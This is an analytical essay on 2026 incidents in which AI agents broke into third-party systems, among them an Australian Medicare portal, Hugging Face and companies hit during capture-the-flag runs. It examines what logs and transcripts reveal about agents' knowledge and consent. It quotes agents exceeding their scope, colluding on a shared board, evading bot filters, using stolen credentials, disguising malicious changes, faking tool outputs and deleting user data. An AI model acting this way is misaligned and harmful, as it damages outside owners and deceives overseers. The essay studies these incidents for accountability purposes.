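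The lines are much weaker evidence of what the agent knew. The server sent the word "withdrawn", but the program that runs the agent's tools may have shortened the reply to "error" before passing it to the model. The agent may have read the whole reply but believed the firm was a mock company in an exercise. It may have found the staff login in the publisher's own files, under the heading "printer access", and assumed that the firm had issued it as a replacement. An agent that understood the refusal and ignored it would leave the same four lines. The agent presumably chose its next step in the seven minutes between the second and third lines, but the log has no entries for that time because the agent sent the server no requests.

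Web servers usually record the result of each request as a number. The code 403 means the server understood the request but refused it, 429 means the visitor has sent too many requests, and 503 means the server is temporarily unable to respond. A 403 followed by a success suggests that the visitor got round a restriction, while a 503 followed by a success may only mean that the visitor tried again later. Investigators should therefore check the codes before describing a failed request as a refusal.

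A log records only one sequence of events, so it can't show that the agent could have done otherwise. The agent changed logins after each refusal, which suggests that the refusals affected its behaviour and so bears on the fifth element. But a simple program that tries every login on a list would do the same without understanding what a refusal is.

Sometimes a log does not even identify the intruder. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

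*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues more generally that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its developers intended. When researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. A benign explanation, such as a misread instruction, could defeat the claim that the publisher's agent knew it lacked permission, but the entry would still have been made without permission.

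### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. It visited a government portal that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and gained access to material that was not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

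Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first used the portal normally. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that it chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that the blocks clearly meant "no", and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent also wrote files onto an internal server. The government's systems failed to detect any of this. OpenAI found it in August, while reviewing its agents' activity after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September.

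Albanese's description of the agent as not taking no for an answer implies that it understood the portal's refusals as the owner's wish. A log can establish only that the portal sent refusals and that the agent later got past them. The agent might have treated them as a fault to work around, as a person does when a web form rejects a correctly typed address. It probably wrote files to the server on purpose, since that is hard to do by accident, but it may not have considered whether the owner allowed it.

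The two sides also give different accounts of what the agent reached. Albanese spoke of public and non-public files, while OpenAI said that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. A good log can show whether the agent opened a file or only saw its name, because listing a folder and fetching a file from it are normally separate requests.

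An agent looking for real Australian statistics on the internet has good reason to treat an Australian government site as real, so it is less likely than an agent in a hacking exercise to have thought the site was fake. But OpenAI said the run was part of an internal evaluation, and a model that suspects it is being tested may doubt what it sees.

| Element | What is known | What the known facts suggest | What is missing from the public account |
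|---|---|---|---|
| A real third party existed, and the agent believed so | The portal belongs to the Australian government | The agent took it for a real government site | Anything the agent wrote about whether the site was real |
| Consent was missing | The government calls the access unauthorised | The blocks marked the limit of what visitors may see | The wording of the blocks and the portal's terms |
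| The agent was aware of this | The portal sent refusals | The agent understood that the owner had refused | The text that reached the agent, and its reasoning |
| The agent could have done otherwise | It appears to have used three other Australian sites normally | It was able to keep to public information | Whether those sites refused it anything, and how it behaves when a refusal is clearer |
| The awareness bore on the act | The agent got past the blocks after meeting them | The refusals changed its approach | Whether it treated them as refusals or as faults |

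OpenAI referred to its "models", while ministers referred to one agent. If several runs visited the portal, investigators need to know whether the run that received the refusals was also the one that got past them.

Later reporting has focused on the people involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages to trace delays and worries in Canberra. Such messages can show when officials learned of the breach, but not what the agent understood in June.

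### The Gemini and Muse Spark incidents

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May 2026. If none of the companies had agreed to take part, all three entries were unauthorised. A wrong address could hardly explain three entries, but a false belief that everything within reach belonged to the test would explain them all, so the number of entries alone does not show that Gemini knew it lacked permission. To determine whether it knew, an investigator would need to know how the prompt described the limits of the test and whether anything the model read on the companies' systems contradicted that description.

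Meta disclosed its own incident in August. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* described it as smaller than OpenAI's. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, groups an incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark with the Hugging Face attack as cases that exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. Such weaknesses help explain how a model could reach something it should not have reached, but they are not evidence about its state of mind. To assess that, investigators would need to know what Muse Spark had read about its surroundings before it acted.

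### METR's framework for investigating incidents

According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, proposed on 28 July 2026 that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents like these and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would mainly try to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

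METR is therefore asking mainly about propensities, or how a model tends to act in certain conditions, while whether an agent knowingly violated someone's consent is a question about one entry. Most of the evidence METR asks for would help answer both questions.

| What METR asks for | What it could reveal about an intrusion | Element it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | Which notices reached the agent, and what it wrote about them before it entered | The agent's belief that the third party was real; its awareness that consent was missing |
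| The ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour | Whether the agent acts differently when the refusal is clearer or the harm greater | Awareness; the ability to do otherwise; whether awareness bore on the act |
| Staff interviews | What the operator meant to allow, and whether anyone had asked the owner | Whether consent was missing |
| Searches of training data | How often similar incidents occurred in training | The ability to do otherwise, indirectly |
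| Ablation of training data | Whether leaving out part of the data changes the behaviour | The ability to do otherwise, very indirectly |

Transcripts need to be complete because an investigator can't tell in advance which line will matter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, learned this in its own inquiry. In July it reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found those runs in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found no other case as serious.

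A transcript records only one run. One of METR's questions is whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. To judge whether the agent was responsive to reasons, investigators similarly need to know whether a weightier reason would have stopped it. They can only find out by running the same model again, with the same tools, from the same point.

Staff interviews can overturn a conclusion drawn from the transcript. Suppose the transcript shows that the publisher's agent read the letter of refusal, wrote that it had no permission and went in anyway. An interview might then reveal that the publisher's manager had phoned the firm that morning and got its agreement to let the agent fetch the file. In that case, the agent wrongly believed it was violating the firm's consent, much as Thomson's Alfred was wrong about the poison.

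METR proposes using a language model to classify the training data by giving it a description of the behaviour and having it label each example that matches. This could show how often similar situations appeared in training. Ablation, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves, can help identify what caused the behaviour. If a model trained without tasks that reward getting past blocks stops at the first refusal, those tasks probably helped to cause the behaviour.

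That would help a developer prevent another intrusion, but it is weaker evidence that the original agent could have turned back, because the retrained model is a different one. Fischer and Ravizza's test of control keeps the process that produced the act the same and changes the reasons presented to it, whereas ablation changes the process itself. An ablation could therefore explain where a tendency came from without showing whether any warning would have stopped the original agent.

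METR also asks how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it tried to deceive people and whether several instances colluded. Changes in reasoning matter because an agent may realise that a machine belongs to an outsider only after entering it. In that case, entering was not a knowing violation, but staying might be. Deception can be evidence of awareness, since people seldom hide what they think everyone would accept. But an agent that conceals a shortcut from its developer may know that the developer would object without having thought about the machine's owner.

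The framework deals almost entirely with the developer's side of an incident. To learn whether consent was missing, investigators also need evidence from the owner, such as the notices on display that day and the list of people with valid logins. In the Medicare case, the owner's log and the developer's transcript would be most useful together because, if their clocks agree, an investigator can match each refusal in the portal's log to what the agent received a moment later and what it did next.

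*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses. The tool information could show whether the word "withdrawn" ever reached the publisher's agent. The paper also sorts the causes of incidents into system faults, contextual features and cognitive errors. One contextual cause is a prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that redirects the agent. An agent that entered the firm's server because a planted message claimed to grant permission would have crossed a boundary because it was deceived. Its transcript would look quite different from that of an agent that had misunderstood its task.

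### What METR counts as knowing

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR rates each case for deception and for overreach, which it defines as how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope.

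The scale has four tiers, which depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They run from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. Within a tier, the overreach score rises with how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing. Neither measure depends on how sure the agent was that it was out of bounds, so an agent that was certain and one that only suspected it could get the same score for the same act. "Knowingly" therefore seems to be a condition for calling something overreach, and the score measures how far the agent went.

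The examples in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggest how a rater might decide that the condition is met. They include breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and bypassing safeguards. An agent can hardly do these things without noticing a barrier, so a rater can infer awareness from the action fairly reliably when the barrier belongs to the operator and the task describes it. The inference is weaker for a stranger's server, where the agent may have noticed the barrier without knowing who put it there or why.

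The scale also measures overreach against what the user intended, not what a third party permitted. An agent told to get the file "wherever it is" could arguably break into the printing firm's server without overreaching by this measure. An agent that cheats in one of METR's tests can score for overreach without affecting any outsider. The collection is therefore good evidence that agents sometimes exceed limits they know about, but it isn't a count of knowing violations of consent.

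METR used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to place each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents came from Anthropic's published account of Opus 4.7, so in those cases the model was grading its own conduct. Public documents often contain little about an incident, and METR acknowledges that this makes grading harder. Of the 24 public cases, 21 are from Anthropic's reports on its models and three are from an OpenAI blog post, so the numbers can't be used to compare developers.

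The deception ratings may be more useful for questions of knowledge. In 25 of the 44 cases, METR found elements of overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs. That is reassuring for investigators, who need intact transcripts, but METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

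### The terms on which investigators get access

Companies largely decide whether outsiders learn of an incident. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

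OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack at its headquarters for a few days in July and August. OpenAI set the terms and limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack, although OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for two months. METR still produced a 91-page report, which The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* describes as based on partial access to company data.

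A one-week window seriously limits what investigators can learn about what an agent knew. If agents had been refused in June and passed on a note about it, a run in July might have had that note when it acted, but the original refusal would fall outside the period under review. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though it expected narrower ones to provide basic facts sooner. The report on OpenAI is closer to the narrower kind.

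Reading the material was also difficult. METR used AI models to help analyse the agents' activity, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' reasoning. If an agent writes that it has permission, a model that summarises the transcript may report the permission as a fact. This problem would remain with unlimited access, because no team of people can read millions of transcripts.

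The terms Anthropic announced on 9 September 2026 are considerably broader. METR may see transcripts from outside the periods of the four incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but an extension requires both sides to agree, so Anthropic could refuse one.

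Anthropic has also published the full transcript of its most serious incident, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anyone can now check what signs the model received that its environment was real, and what it wrote about them. In July, Anthropic had inferred what its models believed solely from what they said they believed, and it came to regret this. The public transcript lets others draw their own conclusions. However, most readers can't run Mythos 5 because Anthropic restricts it to selected partners, so they have the first item on METR's list, the transcript, but not the second, access to the model.

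Investigators who have access to evidence may not be free to publish it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based a separate October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on a single internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change. METR's November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research did have redactions. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as acknowledging that they affected some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

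OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, and it chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator who was present before an incident could at least make sure the developer kept the transcripts.

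The eight weeks for METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents ended on 4 November, if they began on the day of the announcement. METR published its report on AI research the next day, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that this report was separate from the investigation of the intrusions. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the intrusions by the start of December.

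## What the agents' reasoning showed in the Hugging Face attack

METR has published its findings on a much larger case, the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended them to work alone, without the internet. But the agents installed software from a shared store, and some noticed traces of one another there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on its task left a message in the store asking for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

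Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scoring. Within hours they could work out any flag without solving the task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this imaginary scorer worked. Their mistake was about what they would gain from the attack, not about whose systems they were attacking, so it doesn't affect whether they knew they lacked permission.

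In its technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. By the end, agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's internal credentials and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

### How the researchers read the transcripts

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI had found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. For the third visit, it searched for mentions of the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. To check that few participants were missing from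 the transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and had an AI model look for the agents that wrote them. The model traced 93 of the messages to the exact step in which an agent wrote them.

Some transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. The researchers gave it a description of one kind of behaviour, such as trying to deceive people. The model went through the transcripts in pieces, picked out passages that fitted the description, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up conclusions. The researchers checked what they could by hand. This method is better at finding examples than at counting them, because any missed passages make the count too low.

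GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Nearly all the rest were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they can't rule it out. They also warn that its credulity towards the agents may have made their account too charitable. A reader with this bias would be more likely to overlook an admission than to invent one, so the bias does little to weaken the admissions the researchers quote.

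In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, an agent altered its own record by making a tool appear to return a result that it had not returned. The researchers found only small tests of this kind, and the agents were preparing to deceive the scorer, not people. The agents showed no interest in changing their chains of thought, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The tampering therefore casts more doubt on the record of what the agents did than on the record of what they thought, although a more skilful alteration could have escaped notice.

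OpenAI also limited the researchers to publishing thirty passages of reasoning word for word, so they paraphrased others. Some of the most important passages, including the one in which an agent declined to join the attack, are public only as paraphrases.

### What the agents wrote about their scope

OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only the intended weakness and had warned that any other approach would fail. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A third asked itself whether a step would be ethical and within its task. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often recognised that they or others were doing something unintended. They found no agent that thought the attack was an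 intended part of the test.

The second agent's remark is better evidence than the first's because it includes a decision. The agent stated the limit, gave two reasons for ignoring it and resolved to carry on. If its reasoning reflects why it acted, it knowingly exceeded its scope. The researchers don't say what the first agent did after its remark.

It is hard to tell how common such awareness was. The finding about scope comes from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random from the first 285, and the researchers don't say how many of these contained a remark like the ones above. They later ran twelve scans over the full set, on subjects such as deception and helping other agents, but none on scope.

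If every transcript in the sample had contained one, the true share among the 285 could still be as low as about 90 per cent with a sample of 30, or about 74 per cent with a sample of 10, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Neither figure would apply to all 700 attackers, because OpenAI had chosen the 285 for their signs of intrusion, and an agent that wrote at length about Hugging Face was more likely to be among them. The scans are good evidence that some agents knew they were exceeding their task and that this was not rare, but they can't show that all 700 knew.

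### Why exceeding the scope is not enough

An agent can know that it has gone beyond what its operator allowed without knowing that the machine's owner has not consented. For example, the publisher's agent might disobey an instruction to stay out of other machines and still believe that the printing firm lets former customers fetch their files.

The word "authorizes" in the first agent's sentence makes this difference easy to miss. OpenAI set the task and ran the target server, so it permitted an attack on that server as both operator and owner. Hugging Face's systems were outside the task and belonged to someone else, but the agent wrote only that the user hadn't authorized an attack on them. A person who wrote that would almost certainly have had both facts in mind. The model had presumably learned in training that Hugging Face is a separate company with private systems, but it may not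 have used that knowledge at this step.

The table compares five passages from different agents. Only the last three refer to permission or harm beyond the operator's instructions.

| What the agent wrote | What it implies about the operator's scope | What it implies about the owner's consent |
|---|---|---|
| The user had authorised only the target server | Hugging Face was outside it | Nothing directly |
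| The attack was out of scope, but the task was impossible and peers were doing it | The attack was outside it | Nothing |
| The board had not prohibited using certain credentials outside Hugging Face, so it was free to see what they opened | Nothing | It treated the other agents' silence as permission |
| Somebody was making unsanctioned use of a third party's data, so it should stop, except perhaps for reading | OpenAI may not have sanctioned the use | The data's owner may not have sanctioned the use |
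| It had come across evidence of a real breach of Hugging Face and should avoid using the secrets | Nothing | The secrets belonged to someone else and were not for it to use |

The agent in the third row asked a sensible question but looked to its fellow agents for the answer, and they had no more right than it did to permit the use of a stranger's credentials. If it believed they could give permission, it was mistaken. If it never considered the credentials' owner, it wasn't aware that the owner's permission was missing, although it should have been.

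The fourth agent comes closest to a knowing violation, because it recognised that the data belonged to a third party and left itself a possible exception. But it's unclear whose sanction was missing when the data was called "unsanctioned", and the researchers marked the words about reading as uncertain in their paraphrase. The fifth agent recognised the owner's interest more clearly, but it decided to leave the secrets alone. An investigator can't combine the fifth agent's awareness with the second agent's decision, because they come from different runs.

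A few agents may also have been confused about what Hugging Face's systems were for. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents sometimes thought Hugging Face hosted part of the scorer or some of the target programs. The agent that coordinated much of the work on the board also hoped this was true, although it thought the systems were probably separate. An agent with this belief could have thought it was attacking OpenAI's own test. It would still have had little reason to think it could take whatever else it found there, since hosting part of the test on Hugging Face's systems would not give OpenAI a claim to everything else on them.

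The agents would also have needed separate permission from Hugging Face, which owned the systems, from the researchers who had put private datasets on them, and from the users whose account credentials the agents used. What an agent knew about objections therefore has to be assessed for each party. An agent might have known that a researcher had restricted a dataset without having thought about the person whose account it was using to get it.

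### Signs that the owners objected

Other evidence may show that agents understood the owners' wishes even though they didn't write about consent. On 9 July, the agent that had started the message board found a dataset on Hugging Face whose owner approved each applicant by hand. It considered asking the board whether anybody had Hugging Face credentials. The next day, agents applied for access to private datasets. A few applications succeeded, others received no answer, and some datasets did not accept applications. On 11 July, after one agent had found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, many agents used it to download private datasets.

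Someone who applies for permission normally knows that they need it and don't yet have it. An agent that applied, heard nothing and then took the same data would therefore have known it lacked permission, even without a refusal. But Wijk and colleagues don't report whether any single agent did all three, so the agents that took the data may not have been the ones that applied.

In one application, an agent with several stolen credentials to choose from used those of an account that looked well established, because it thought the owner reviewing the request would be more likely to approve it. The agent had considered what the owner would decide and posed as someone else to get approval. Any consent it received would have been obtained by deceiving the owner about who was asking. The same may be true of the successful applications, since OpenAI told the researchers that it had seen no agent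 succeed in creating its own account.

The credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet are weaker evidence of a knowing violation. The agent that found them wrote, "We now have existing HF accounts," so it evidently understood that the accounts already belonged to someone. But it might have assumed that anyone was allowed to use a published credential. That assumption could not apply to the credentials that agents later took from inside Hugging Face, because nobody had published those.

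Hugging Face also blocked some agents as bots. One found that every route it had tried was still blocked, inferred that the company's detection was very broad, and planned to try connections that would look more like those of ordinary home users. It had therefore understood the block as deliberate, not a fault. Its reasoning is better evidence of this than a server log, which would show only repeated attempts. But an agent can't learn from a bot filter whether it may read a particular dataset, and many people get around such filters for harmless reasons.

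On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. This was about as clear a refusal as an owner can give, but the agents that the researchers quote didn't describe it as one. One received a 503, the code for a temporary fault, reasonably concluded that the service was probably overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover. Another found that its credential was no longer valid and told the board that this line of attack was finished.

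The agents' misleading labels are probably the best evidence that they expected Hugging Face to object. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. Another described a malicious file as a test. The labels disguised the changes from Hugging Face's staff, who were the people most likely to read them.

An innocent explanation is possible but unconvincing. When the researchers had a second AI agent review the first case, it replied that the intruder had approval from the message board and might, as far as it knew, have had the repository owner's approval too. If the intruder believed the owner had approved, it wasn't knowingly violating consent, but then the stolen credentials and the false label would be hard to explain. Wijk and colleagues consider the behaviour plainly malicious and deceptive,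 and cite the second agent's reply as an example of how charitable their AI readers could be.

Another agent considered keeping its method from the board for a time "to avoid swarm and service patch". A patch is a repair that closes a weakness, so the agent may have expected Hugging Face to shut it out when it discovered the method. The researchers are unsure what the agent meant, and they think a repair was unlikely in the time available.

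The false labels and the choice of a more convincing account make it likely that at least a few agents understood that an owner would refuse them and worked around that refusal. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about scope because it comes from individual episodes and requires inferring what an agent believed from its attempt to hide something. In the passages the researchers published, no agent wrote that it would go ahead even though Hugging Face had not agreed.

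### Agents that held back

One agent declined to take part. It noticed malicious datasets on Hugging Face, guessed that another agent had uploaded them, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Another agent had obtained a key that let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do so because that was outside its task and, in the researchers' paraphrase, posed "huge ethical risks." Although it avoided this damage, it kept using its other stolen credentials to gain access.

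In the most detailed case, the agents had broken into a computing environment that a customer of another company was renting, and one of them found that it could send email from there. It considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to explain the research and ask for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, so it decided to consult the board and "ask consent". Another agent vetoed the plan as unwanted contact, and the first agent obeyed.

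The agent asked for the other agents' consent, not the dataset owner's. The vetoed email would have asked the owner, though it might not have produced valid consent, since it would have come from a stranger's mail account and probably wouldn't have explained who was really asking. Still, an agent that treats its peers as the ones whose permission matters either misunderstands what consent is for or uses the word only to mean coordination within a team.

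The agent that vetoed the email used the name 38148c on the board. An agent with that name had found the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract files from the company's servers. The researchers think a recurring name usually meant the same agent. If that was true here, the agent refused to deceive a person but was willing to break into a company's systems. This looks inconsistent, but the refusal suggests that some moral considerations could change what the agent did.

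The agents also had rules of their own about ownership and permission. They named an "owner" for a shared file, put holds on changes and gave one another time to object. In one case, a file vanished while its owner wasn't responding. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission. It looked at what others had done in similar cases, announced a countdown and restored the file only when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Other agents followed the rules less carefully, and one allowed about forty seconds for a veto before going ahead. Agents that can do this have a working grasp of ownership and consent, but they seldom applied it to Hugging Face.

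These cases bear on whether the agents could have done otherwise. The agent that spared Hugging Face's machines seems to have had the control that Fischer and Ravizza describe, because it recognised a moral reason and stopped short of a harmful act. It is harder to conclude that a different agent could have stopped, because the runs that declined and the runs that attacked had read different messages and had different tasks, and the published examples of restraint are few. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

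Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. The rest may have objected, but they may also have been busy with other projects or short of time, so the numbers don't settle the matter either. The researchers couldn't rerun the internal model to find out, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and said that its own researchers had no access to it either.

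### No agent told a human

The researchers also scanned all their transcripts for agents that tried to alert a person or thought about it. The scan found ten passages, of which three to six were genuine. In each genuine case, the agent considered alerting someone but didn't.

According to the AI agent that analysed these passages, some agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. The agent that had come across evidence of a real breach asked itself whether it could notify anyone and answered, "No user." None of them searched for a way to report, even though agents on the same board were navigating the internet for other purposes. Some turned to the board instead, including one that saw a private key in a log and posted a call for urgent containment there, as though the board were the responsible authority.

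This silence is poor evidence of what most of the agents knew. An agent that reported nothing may not have noticed the problem, may not have cared, or may have been taking part in the attack. The few agents that considered raising an alarm provide better evidence, because it makes sense to consider reporting exposed credentials only if someone else would want to know about them. Those agents recognised that an outsider would see something wrong, though the researchers don't say whether those agents also took part in the attack.

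### Peer pressure and training

OpenAI explains the behaviour mainly by its causes and quotes hardly any of the agents' reasoning. It blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal. It also says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. By its count, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most therefore had both motives, but the AI agent judged the scorer to be the main one for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Which motive was stronger hardly matters for the question of consent, since either way the agents were looking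 for private material that belonged to other people.

There is strong evidence that impossible tasks led agents to the board. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the discussion. The impossible tasks explain why an agent looked for another way, but not what it believed about the people whose systems it entered.

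Some agents may have continued because of peer pressure, rather than because each weighed the matter and chose. The agent that wrote "peers doing it" treated the behaviour of others as a reason to continue. On other projects, agents pressed one another to take risks that would ruin their own chances of passing, and one agreed, writing "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. If so, some attackers could have believed they were following an extended version of their task.

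Direct orders can't account for most of the agents that joined, however. Among the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, the AI agent found that only 25 had an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons, and 21 had a wish to help peers. At least one agent also saw that the board had no official standing, since it noted that its task did not tell agents to help one another and that the board was therefore risky. Pressure doesn't remove knowledge either, as the case of the bank clerk at gunpoint shows. Strong enough pressure could leave an agent without a real choice, but some agents vetoed, delayed or declined, so it didn't overwhelm every run.

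Training may explain the same behaviour more simply. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents also improvised other ways to communicate, and the training then reinforced this. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs behind the internal model. An agent with this history might join a group effort out of habit. Its remarks about scope could then be accurate without having influenced whether it joined.

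The same training also rewarded agents for getting past obstacles. OpenAI describes an agent that had to set the time shown on a social media post, on a site that had no such function. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. The machine and the site both belonged to OpenAI's training environment, so the agent exceeded its scope without wronging any outsider. A model that has met many barriers of this kind may learn to treat barriers as problems to solve. When it later meets a stranger's barrier, it may recognise that the barrier is in its way without considering that someone has a right to keep it out. This would explain why the agents wrote so much more about their task's limits than about Hugging Face's wishes.

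An agent can be influenced by habit and peer pressure and still know what it is doing. The agent that chose a stolen account because its owner looked established had a plan that depended on what another person would agree to, so it was doing more than joining in or solving a puzzle. Other agents wrote only about scope. Training is still a good explanation of why they carried on, and we can't tell from their words whether they considered the owner.

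After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding program that customers use. Those instructions include, for coding agents, encouragement to stay within bounds. The result suggests that what a model reads can prevent such behaviour. But OpenAI changed the surrounding program as well as the instructions, and the instructions came from the operator. To learn whether an owner's refusal has any effect, a developer would have to keep everything else the same and change only what the owner has told the agent.

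## Agents that were mistaken about whether their targets were real

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly right about whose systems they were attacking. In other intrusions in 2026, agents entered real companies' systems while writing that everything around them was part of a test. If an agent sincerely believes this, it has made a mistake of fact and its entry is not a knowing violation, because an agent that thinks there is no outside owner can't know that the owner hasn't agreed. But an agent can also argue itself into a convenient belief, or act on a belief that it half suspects is false.

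Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Prompted by the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all six by the next day. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent breaks into a fictional company's machine to find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the agents could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. The prompt also set no limits on where they could look.

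The agents therefore had some reason for their mistake. Exercises of this kind often include realistic details, so a convincing website did not by itself show that a company was real. The operator had also told the agents to attack. They were in a similar position to Otsuka's dignitary, who mistook a projected image for a pistol, but she had no further evidence to consider. The agents worked for 10 to 34 hours and kept finding signs that the prompt was wrong.

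### A real company with the right name

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company, whose name was almost identical to the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked the intended target for about 1,800 steps without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company, found the real company's website and remarked that it was real. Later it counted 433 users and called them real too. It downloaded their email addresses, read private data, deleted an account and collected users' chat histories. It stopped only when the system no longer responded. In all four runs the agent eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

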